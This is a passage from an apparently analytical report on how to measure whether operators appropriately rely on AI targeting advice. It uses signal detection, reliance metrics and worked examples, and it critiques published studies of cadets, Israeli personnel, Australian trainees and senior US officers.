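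The share of advice accepted is no better as a measure on its own. Operators accept 90% of the advice with A and 74% with B. Accepting 90% of it at random would make them right 74% of the time, and accepting 74% at random would make them right 64% of the time. Final scores are the same with A and B, so operators using B are much further above chance.

Signal detection theory puts this difference into numbers. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI output. For advice, H is the acceptance rate for right advice and F the acceptance rate for wrong advice:

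d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. For interface A, H is 76/80, or 0.95, and F is 14/20, or 0.70, which gives d' = 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12. For B, H is 0.85 and F is 0.30, so d' = 1.036 + 0.524 = 1.56. A d' of zero means that operators accepted right and wrong advice equally often. The value of c is negative when operators lean towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

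An increase in H, the rate at which people accept right advice, is by itself weak evidence that they have become better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but found no evidence that they helped people distinguish it from wrong advice.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, and this happens often in tests with few planted errors. In the invented study of image analysts, each person saw six wrong labels, and a careful analyst might accept none of them. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) does for a workplace test of AI use. The analyst's F becomes 0.5/7, or 0.07. A score based on so few errors is still very rough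 for any one person.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accepting wrong advice can be worse than rejecting right advice. The first might mean firing on a timber lorry, and the second sending the drone round again. Counting correct decisions ignores this difference. Suppose the first error carries ten penalty points and the second carries one. Interface A then gets 14 × 10 + 4 = 144 points and B gets 6 × 10 + 12 = 72. An operator who rejected every recommendation would get only 80, so with these penalties interface A is worse than ignoring the software.

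The ranking can also go the other way. For a ship under missile attack, rejecting a correct warning may be the disastrous mistake, as it was for the Stark. If that mistake is given ten times the weight of a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 54 and B's is 126. In this example, B does better whenever accepting wrong advice is given more weight than rejecting correct advice, and A does better whenever it is given less. Researchers should therefore agree the weights with the people who will use the system before seeing the results.

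Costs also determine how cautious an operator ought to be, a point that *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) builds into its model of people working with automated classifiers. In the standard model, an operator should accept a recommendation when the evidence favours it by at least this ratio:

β = (share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice)

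If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, β is 0.25. Because most advice is right, the operator should accept it even when the evidence on screen leans somewhat against it. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad, β is 2.5, and the operator should accept the advice only when the evidence clearly supports it. The best value of c is ln(β)/d'.

When both kinds of error cost the same, operators using A are already close to the ideal level of caution and could not get much beyond 82% correct. Operators using B could reach about 85% by accepting more advice. When accepting wrong advice costs ten times as much as rejecting right advice, both groups accept too much. Ideal caution would reduce the cost of A from 144 to about 65 and the cost of B from 72 to about 51. Most of A's extra cost therefore comes from operators accepting advice too readily, which training might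 change without a new display. The rest comes from how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. These estimates assume that d' stays the same as operators become more cautious, which a testbed can check by running the task under two different payoffs.

### What the operator thought before the advice

These rates don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. An operator who mistakes a lorry for a launcher may have followed the AI's label or may already have thought it was a launcher. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only cases where the first answer differs from the advice.

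Suppose that operators on both interfaces did this and were right in 75 of 100 cases before seeing any advice: 60 of the 80 where the software was right, and 15 of the 20 where it was wrong. Suppose also that no operator changes an answer that the software confirms. That leaves 35 disagreements, with the software right in 20 and the operator right in 15.

- The switch rate is the number of answers changed to match the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. It is 25/35, or 71%, for A and 9/35, or 26%, for B.
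- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the operator was wrong and the advice right, and is the share in which the operator changed to the right answer. It is 16/20, or 80%, for A and 8/20, or 40%, for B.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the operator was right and the advice wrong, and is the share in which the operator kept the right answer. It is 6/15, or 40%, for A and 14/15, or 93%, for B.

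Of the 14 wrong recommendations that operators accepted with A, five matched mistakes they had already made, and the software misled them in the other nine. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) should be reported together because a design can improve one at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but people given examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers.

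The switch rate alone doesn't distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it as a measure of reliance and adds RAIR and RSR to judge whether the reliance was appropriate.

Researchers also use the same words for different calculations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed set of measures. Much of the problem is the choice of denominator. With interface A, over-reliance is 70% if researchers divide by all wrong advice. It is 60% if they count only wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer. It is 26% if they divide the nine cases where participants followed such advice by all 35 disagreements, as a formula in the review does. Readers comparing over-reliance rates from two papers need to check which calculation each used.

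The same applies to d'. If researchers use only the disagreements, d' falls to 0.59 for A and 1.25 for B, because this removes the easy cases in which the operator already agreed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with ten existing datasets, none of them military, which include skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d' of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.63, which means they leaned towards their own answers.

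For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far an operator moves from their first estimate toward the software's advice. If an operator expects a convoy to arrive in 40 minutes, the software predicts 60 and the operator settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means the operator ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it doesn't show how much the operator should have relied on the advice. In this example, moving halfway would be too little if the convoy took 58 minutes and too much if it took 41.

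Asking operators for an answer before they see the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so a researcher who adds this step to a plain interface is no longer testing the plain interface. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include one. Researchers can instead use a separate group that works without advice. If 15% of that group call a certain lorry a launcher and 50% of the operators given that wrong label do, the label probably raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points. This comparison gives the average effect of the advice, but it cannot show which operators changed their minds.

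### How often operators follow the software, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't separate following the AI too often or too seldom from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. To separate these faults, they compare people's actual score with three scores that an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the human's first answer and the AI's.

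The baseline is the score from always following the operator or the software, whichever is more accurate overall. In the example, the software is more accurate and scores 80. The benchmark is the score from making the best choice in every case, which is at most 95 because both answers are wrong in five cases. The third score is the best anyone could achieve while following the software exactly as often as the real operators did. Operators using A switched to the software's answer 25 times, but it was right in only 20 of the disagreements. Even an ideal decision-maker who switched that often would therefore make five bad switches and score 90. Operators using B switched nine times, so the best possible score is 84.

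reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the same rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the same rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which operators follow the software | 71% | 26% |
| Ideal share | 57% | 57% |
| Reliance loss | 5/15 = 33% | 11/15 = 73% |
| Discrimination loss | 8/15 = 53% | 2/15 = 13% |

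Both groups fall 13 points short of the benchmark. Operators using A mainly need help seeing when the software is wrong. Operators using B mostly choose well when they switch, but they switch too rarely. The benchmark of 95 is generous because it assumes that someone could always tell which answer was right. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper bound and also calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases. When the evidence is ambiguous and a wrong strike would do great harm, some of the apparent loss with B may be sensible caution.

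The distinction changed the interpretation of a published experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

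In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by using their answers as well as the AI's. The same could happen in a military testbed if the clips are too hard for unaided operators. Human judgement would then add little with any interface, and the researchers might wrongly blame the displays for this.

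### Looking for signs of reflection

An operator can reject a planted error by luck or out of general suspicion. Researchers therefore also record what happens before the decision, to find out whether the operator formed a judgement and checked the advice. Each of these process measures can mislead, because the recorded behaviour may have another explanation.

The simplest measure is whether the operator opened the evidence, such as a thermal image behind a button, before answering. But operators who know that the software logs their clicks may open every image and study none. Response time is also ambiguous, since twenty seconds may mean careful checking, confusion or a wandering mind, and an expert may need only three to check properly. Very short times are easier to interpret, because an operator who accepts a label half a second after it appears has not compared it with anything, unless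 they had already studied the clip. Peh and colleagues leave speed out of their score because someone who sends the AI's output unread will always be fastest.

Eye tracking shows whether the operator looked at the vehicle or only at the label, and in which order, but not how they interpreted what they saw. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, to study workload in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*. EEG may show that someone is working hard, but not whether the effort went into checking the advice.

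Researchers can ask operators to explain their decisions. An operator who writes "no launch tubes, and the load is cold on thermal" has given a reason that others can check against the footage. But people also invent reasons for choices they have already made, or repeat the software's explanation. A reason is better evidence of reflection when it mentions something true that the software's text left out. Requiring reasons for every decision makes people think harder than they otherwise would, so researchers may prefer to ask about a random few.

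Questions after the decision avoid some of this. In the test that Peh and colleagues describe, candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI and then answer questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the work, even when the work is wrong, so the score separates making a mistake from not knowing what one has approved. They cite a study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. In a military version, the screen could go blank after a nomination, and the analyst would then answer which sensors had detected the vehicle and how old each detection was. The questions have to come soon after the decision, because an analyst who judged 60 clips carefully may remember few of them an hour later.

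The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests how well operators understand a scenario as it unfolds. Researchers freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays and ask operators what is where, what it means and what will happen next. They then score the answers against the simulator's data. SAGAT can reveal when an operator has lost track of the battle while approving recommendations. But an operator may score well by reading the software's summary, and one who expects the next freeze may start memorising positions.

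People completing the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The index is useful for measuring the workload an interface places on its users, but it is ambiguous evidence of reflection. A high rating may result from careful thought or a badly arranged screen, and a low rating may result from a clear display or from accepting every AI recommendation.

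A more direct method is to change the evidence and keep the advice the same. Researchers could film a launcher and a lorry that look alike on ordinary video but differ on thermal, and have the AI label both "rocket launcher". If operators accept the label 85% of the time for the launcher and 80% for the lorry, the thermal image has barely affected their decisions, however often they opened it. Acceptance of only 30% for the lorry would show that they used the thermal image, though they might not be able to explain how. The case for reflective engagement is therefore strongest when, in the same decision, the operator opened the evidence before answering, gave an answer that depended on what it contained, and could describe that content afterwards.

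### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. For instance, people may be asked how far they agree that "the AI is trustworthy". Someone may distrust the software but follow it because there is no time to do anything else, or trust it in general but reject a label that looks wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

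People's reliance on AI advice can change even when their reported trust in it does not. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, half of them with explanations of the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have missed the difference in reliance.

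In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with stated reliance accounting for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence more and higher among those who used the AI's explanations more.

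Some papers use the word "reliance" for an attitude. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a dashboard with a conversational assistant for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", meaning what participants say they would do in later tasks. The paper is explicit about this, but a summary could easily drop the word "intended". Questionnaires are still worth including because a unit that dislikes a system may switch it off, and a short test in which everyone must use the system will not reveal that.

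### How many trials are enough

For the gravest mistakes, such as approving an attack on an ambulance, a military will want a test with no failures at all. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ten trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 26%. Peh and colleagues, who use the same calculation for repeated runs of an AI, show that a limit of 10% takes 29 failure-free trials and a limit of 5% takes 59. A limit of 1% takes 299.

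Repeated trials with the same person are rarely independent. Suppose 20 operators each receive 15 planted errors and nobody accepts one. The 300 trials give an apparent limit of 1%, but each operator's responses are correlated, so the total needs the same correction as in the study of image analysts. It is divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ is the correlation between one operator's responses. With m = 15 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 38, and the limit is about 8%.

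When there are no failures, the correction is rough, and researchers cannot estimate ρ from the test because everyone behaved identically. They must take ρ from a pilot or an earlier study and should show the result for several values. They should also scrutinize the planted errors, because if all 20 operators saw the same 15 clips, the result may not hold for other clips.

As with the image analysts, recruiting more operators helps far more than adding trials. With 100 operators and three errors each, the total is still 300, but at the same ρ of 0.2 the design effect is only 1.4 and the limit is 1.4%. Armed forces can seldom spare that many people. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) expect tens of test participants at best for most systems, each running a small number of cases. Even if unlimited trials showed that none of 20 operators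 approves without checking, such people could still make up about 14% of the force.

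## Whether military personnel follow AI advice

Only a few published experiments have measured how military personnel respond to AI advice. The most direct evidence of mistakes comes from West Point cadets, who did a task taken from a survey of civilians. That survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice that was often wrong.

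### The aircraft task

Participants first learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and feedback after each one. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

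After each answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. In about one in nine rounds, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

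The advice was right or wrong at random and was wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Anyone who knew this would have ignored the advice, but the descriptions of the advisers did not reveal it. The adviser described as "extensively tested" also made as many mistakes as the one described as still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a human. Switching after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points more likely in harder rounds, and about one point less likely for each extra question a participant had answered correctly during practice.

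Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's prior knowledge of AI affects their trust in it. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, those with a little to trust it too much, and those with a lot to judge it about right. Switching after AI advice did rise with background and then fall, but the effect is small. The regression coefficients imply that someone at the peak would switch about five percentage points more often than someone with no background.

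The measure doesn't establish that the peak is automation bias, because it counts switches to right and wrong advice equally. The curve shows who was willing to change their mind, but not who made more mistakes by doing so.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are suitable participants because there is no reason to expect them to identify aircraft differently from the relatively junior personnel who would do it in a real operation. But the civilians averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising the task, and guessing would give 2.5, so many of them probably had no firm judgement of their own for the advice to change.

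### West Point cadets on the same task

Kahn and colleagues gave the task to West Point cadets in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The analysis covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. The paper's regression gives 8.3% and 18.2% for what seems to be the same outcome because it uses a different denominator.

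The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 519, almost exactly the 516 rounds behind the 3.9%. So the denominator includes the rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed it into error. The regression leaves those rounds out. The paper does not give the exact split between right and wrong advice, but it should be close to half and half:

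| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI and AI background. It covers 870 rounds, somewhat fewer than half the total, presumably because some people left questions unanswered. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The 8% and 18% figures are the useful ones for a military that wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will change an operator's mind.

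The 8% figure understates over-reliance because it leaves out cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft and whose mistake the wrong advice then confirmed. It also understates how persuasive the advice was to cadets who started with the right answer. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 199 times for cadets and 414 times for civilians. It would have changed the answer in 10% of those cases for cadets and 35% for civilians, putting relative self-reliance at about 90% and 65%. These figures are rough because practice had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups may be wider than the published percentages show.

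The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that cadets were no more willing than civilians to take good advice. But the cadets' count is 229 rejections in about 258 rounds with correct advice, which would mean they rejected it almost nine times in ten. If their first answer was right in 77% of those rounds, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 and could have rejected it in only about 59. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets kept their answer because the algorithm had just confirmed it.

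Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust of the advice, such as confidence in their own answer. Cases where people already agreed with the advice are a more serious problem, because they make the two groups look alike when they may not be. These cases also undermine the paper's finding that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. A proper comparison of the groups would count only cases where people initially disagreed with the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues do.

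The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it. Cadets scored higher than civilians on AI background (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from zero to one). But in the regression, neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice, and cadets still had about 60% lower odds of doing so. The cadets were also mostly men at one American institution, surveyed three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries. Their own course director had asked them to take part, and they may simply have paid more attention.

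Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to evidence of reliability. This is sensible if such descriptions are true. In this experiment, the descriptions did not reflect the adviser's reliability, so cadets gained nothing by responding to them. A military that overstated its software's testing could mislead the same people.

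### The replica targeting system in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, 2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, tested decisions about air strikes and other attacks. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. No other study of this kind has nearly as many military participants.

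According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have too readily assumed that commanders will defer to AI, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

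The study is good evidence against one version of that assumption, that soldiers give more weight to advice from a machine than from a person. Unless some of the recommendations were wrong, it doesn't show whether soldiers would catch a machine's mistakes. The abstract, Shereshevsky's summary and the project's page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, mention no planted errors. The project's page describes a comparison between intelligence from AI and intelligence from human analysts.

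Without planted errors, approval rates show which source people prefer but not whether they were right to approve. For example, officers might approve 90% of the strikes proposed by an analyst and 80% of those proposed by software, regardless of whether the proposals are sound. Researchers comparing the two rates would find algorithm aversion, but the officers would also be accepting 80% of the software's mistakes, which is severe over-reliance. The study's finding of no automation bias therefore does not rule out careless approval, which press reports alleged in Gaza.

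Calling the result "algorithm aversion" also assumes that the software was more reliable than the analysts in the scenarios. If the analysts were more reliable, or if participants had good reason to think so, preferring them was reasonable. Someone about to approve a strike that may kill civilians might also want a named person to be accountable for the intelligence.

The explanation condition has attracted the most interest because interface designers could copy it. A reader's comment under Schneier's post, which cites the paper's figures, says the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

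If the source data appeared throughout the second experiment and nowhere in the first, the explanation result depends on a comparison between the two experiments, and its reliability depends on how well their participants matched. The gap could also have closed because people approved more of the software's strikes, fewer of the analysts', or some of both, and each would have different implications for civilians near the target. A smaller gap also doesn't show that anyone used the data to judge the strike, since three lines of supporting detail may reassure an officer who has not thought about any of them.

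To test whether participants notice bad advice, the researchers could change the evidence in the replica and keep the advice the same. For example, one of the three data points in some scenarios could show that the target was last seen two days earlier. If participants were using the data, they should approve the advice less often in those scenarios.

### Australian trainees and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment that included wrong AI advice. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner controlling a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint and protecting colleagues on foot. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee either clicked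 the mouse to fire or let the clip run to its end.

The rule was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone. The researchers added boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. A third of the 24 scenarios had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none.

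The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes and that the labels' influence was negligible. But a non-significant result from 81 people does not show that the influence was negligible, because a sample that small could miss a real effect.

The published standard errors show how large an effect the experiment could have missed. The model has one coefficient for correct labels and another for no labels, and the coefficients for all three conditions appear to sum to zero. If so, the difference between correct and incorrect labels is twice the first coefficient plus the second. For the higher-resolution rifle-and-camera clips, this difference is 2 × 0.00 + 0.14 = 0.14 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right decision. If the three conditions were equally common,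 its standard error is about √3 × 0.21 = 0.36, and the 95% range is −0.57 to 0.85.

The table converts log-odds to accuracy, which is easier to picture. For a scene in which trainees with incorrect labels would decide correctly half the time, it shows the accuracy they would reach with correct labels.

| Clips | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, higher resolution | 53% | 36% to 70% |
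| Rifle or camera, lower resolution | 43% | 22% to 68% |
| Gun or phone, higher resolution | 67% | 35% to 89% |
| Gun or phone, lower resolution | 44% | 17% to 75% |

Even in the most precise row, correct labels could have raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 14. Averaging the four rows as though they were independent still leaves a range of 40% to 64%. Labels could have changed accuracy less on the gun-and-phone clips than the table suggests, because trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time whatever the labels. But wrong advice changed the West Point cadets' answers in only about 8% of cases, and an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed here, so the Australian and American results are compatible.

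The same estimates imply that, in the higher-resolution clips of the first series, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many errors in those clips, but the experiment gives no sign that they did.

One possible reason is that the trainees were warned that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues, who gave the warning, suggest that some trainees may have decided to ignore the labels altogether. Every trainee received the warning, so the experiment could not measure its effect. Even without it, the trainees had reason to be wary, since half of the labelled scenarios had incorrect labels.

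The labels also could not establish hostile intent. The briefing said that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even when a "rifle" label was correct, the trainee still had to watch what the person did. Software that recommended firing or holding fire might have had more influence, for better or worse.

### What senior US officers say they trust

Surveys don't require researchers to build a task, but they measure attitudes toward AI rather than whether people follow its advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals. He used a conjoint survey, which randomly combines features of an imaginary product or policy so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's opinion of it.

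Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. Officers then rated their trust from one to five, which Lushenko converted to a scale from zero to one.

Civilian deaths affected trust most, reducing it by an average of 0.31 between the lowest and highest levels of deaths. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with sharing control with a human. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

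None of these officers received advice from an AI, and their ratings seem to mix trust in the software with approval of the operation. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but a system can hit exactly what its commander chose and still kill many civilians. An officer who gives it a low score may be condemning the operation rather than doubting the software.

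The West Point study measured both attitudes and behaviour, and its results are a reason for caution about predicting one from the other. Cadets were more sceptical than the matched civilians about whether AI is more accurate than people, and they followed wrong advice less often. But after the regression controlled for cadet status, trust scores did not predict whether people would follow wrong advice. Lushenko's results are more useful for predicting which systems senior officers will agree to buy and field than how an operator will treat a particular recommendation.

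### Why the results differ

The five studies seem to conflict. Some people followed bad advice, others preferred human sources, and others showed no detectable reaction to AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' tasks and measures.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Wrong advice | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 civilians | Pictures of aircraft | About half | Any change of answer |
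| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Pictures of aircraft | About half | Changing to a wrong answer; not changing to a right one |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Proposed strikes | None mentioned | Approval, by source |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainees | Video of a stranger | Half of labelled scenarios | Right decision, by type of label |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Descriptions of AI systems | No advice | Trust rating |

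People appear to depend less on an adviser when they can examine the evidence themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly, and the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden, people switched their answers more often. Similarly, the source of the intelligence mattered in the first Israeli experiment, where participants had little else to go on, but stopped mattering when they had more detail. A commander who approves a strike from a line of text and a still picture has evidence more like that of the participants in the first Israeli experiment than that of the Australian trainees, so the trainees' apparent indifference to labels is little evidence of how that commander would respond.

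High stakes may make people more reluctant to accept AI advice, as Shereshevsky argues. The aircraft task had no consequences for anyone, while the Israeli scenarios involved possible civilian deaths, and the preference for human sources was strongest when the most civilians could die. But according to the Israeli study's published summaries, rejecting the software always meant not attacking, so a participant who was reluctant to kill civilians on uncertain intelligence would have responded the same way as one who distrusted algorithms.

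A fairer test would include software that advises against a strike. An officer who distrusts the algorithm should doubt that advice too, but one who is cautious about killing should welcome it. In the aircraft task, the teammate could call an aircraft either friendly or hostile, but Kahn and colleagues report one error rate for both kinds of advice combined. This hides any difference between the two, which would matter greatly to an air-defence crew.

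Researchers also described the adviser differently. They warned the Australians that labels could be wrong, while some of the advice given to the cadets came with an assurance of extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, so the cadets' response to them is the best evidence in these studies that wording alone can change how often military personnel follow advice. It is therefore plausible that the warning to the Australians explains the labels' weak effect.

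The evidence on training is weaker because participants at West Point and in Australia were not randomly assigned to it. Almost half of the Australian trainees had taken a university course in military ethics, but the published estimates do not separate them from the rest. To find out whether a course reduces over-reliance, an army could teach it to a randomly chosen half of a cadet class and then give the whole class the same test.

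The studies also define bias differently. Kahn and colleagues count a change from a right answer to a wrong one, while the Israeli team would have counted a preference for software over human analysts. Dobos and colleagues looked for a difference between correct and incorrect labels, but this measure does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Trainees who ignored every label would show no difference. They could not be misled by false labels, but they would also be rejecting the correct ones. This would be dangerous in the camera clips, where trainees left to their own judgement usually shot someone who posed no threat.

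## Interfaces that show reasons, confidence and reliability

The Australian trainees saw labels that gave a conclusion, such as "rifle", with no grounds for it. Designers can add the evidence behind a recommendation, a stated reason, a confidence figure, the software's past record, or a forecast of what will happen if the operator agrees. Researchers often call all of these transparency, but each helps an operator catch different mistakes.

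### One wrong recommendation in six forms

Suppose software reports a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood, and the vehicle is really a timber lorry.

| Display | What appears on the screen | How it could help the operator catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Rocket launcher. Recommend artillery strike." | It offers nothing to check |
| Source evidence | The same, with the drone image, a thermal image and a 40-minute-old radio intercept | The logs are visible and the intercept is old |
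| Stated reason | "Parallel tubes on load bed. Radio signal matches launcher unit." | The operator knows to look at the load bed |
| Confidence | "Confidence: 84%" | It may prompt a second look, but not at anything in particular |
| Past reliability | "Near woodland, 7 in 10 launcher labels were right." | It warns about all such labels equally |
| Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Shells land in 12 minutes. Assumes the vehicle stays parked." | It exposes a doubt about the strike, but none about the vehicle |

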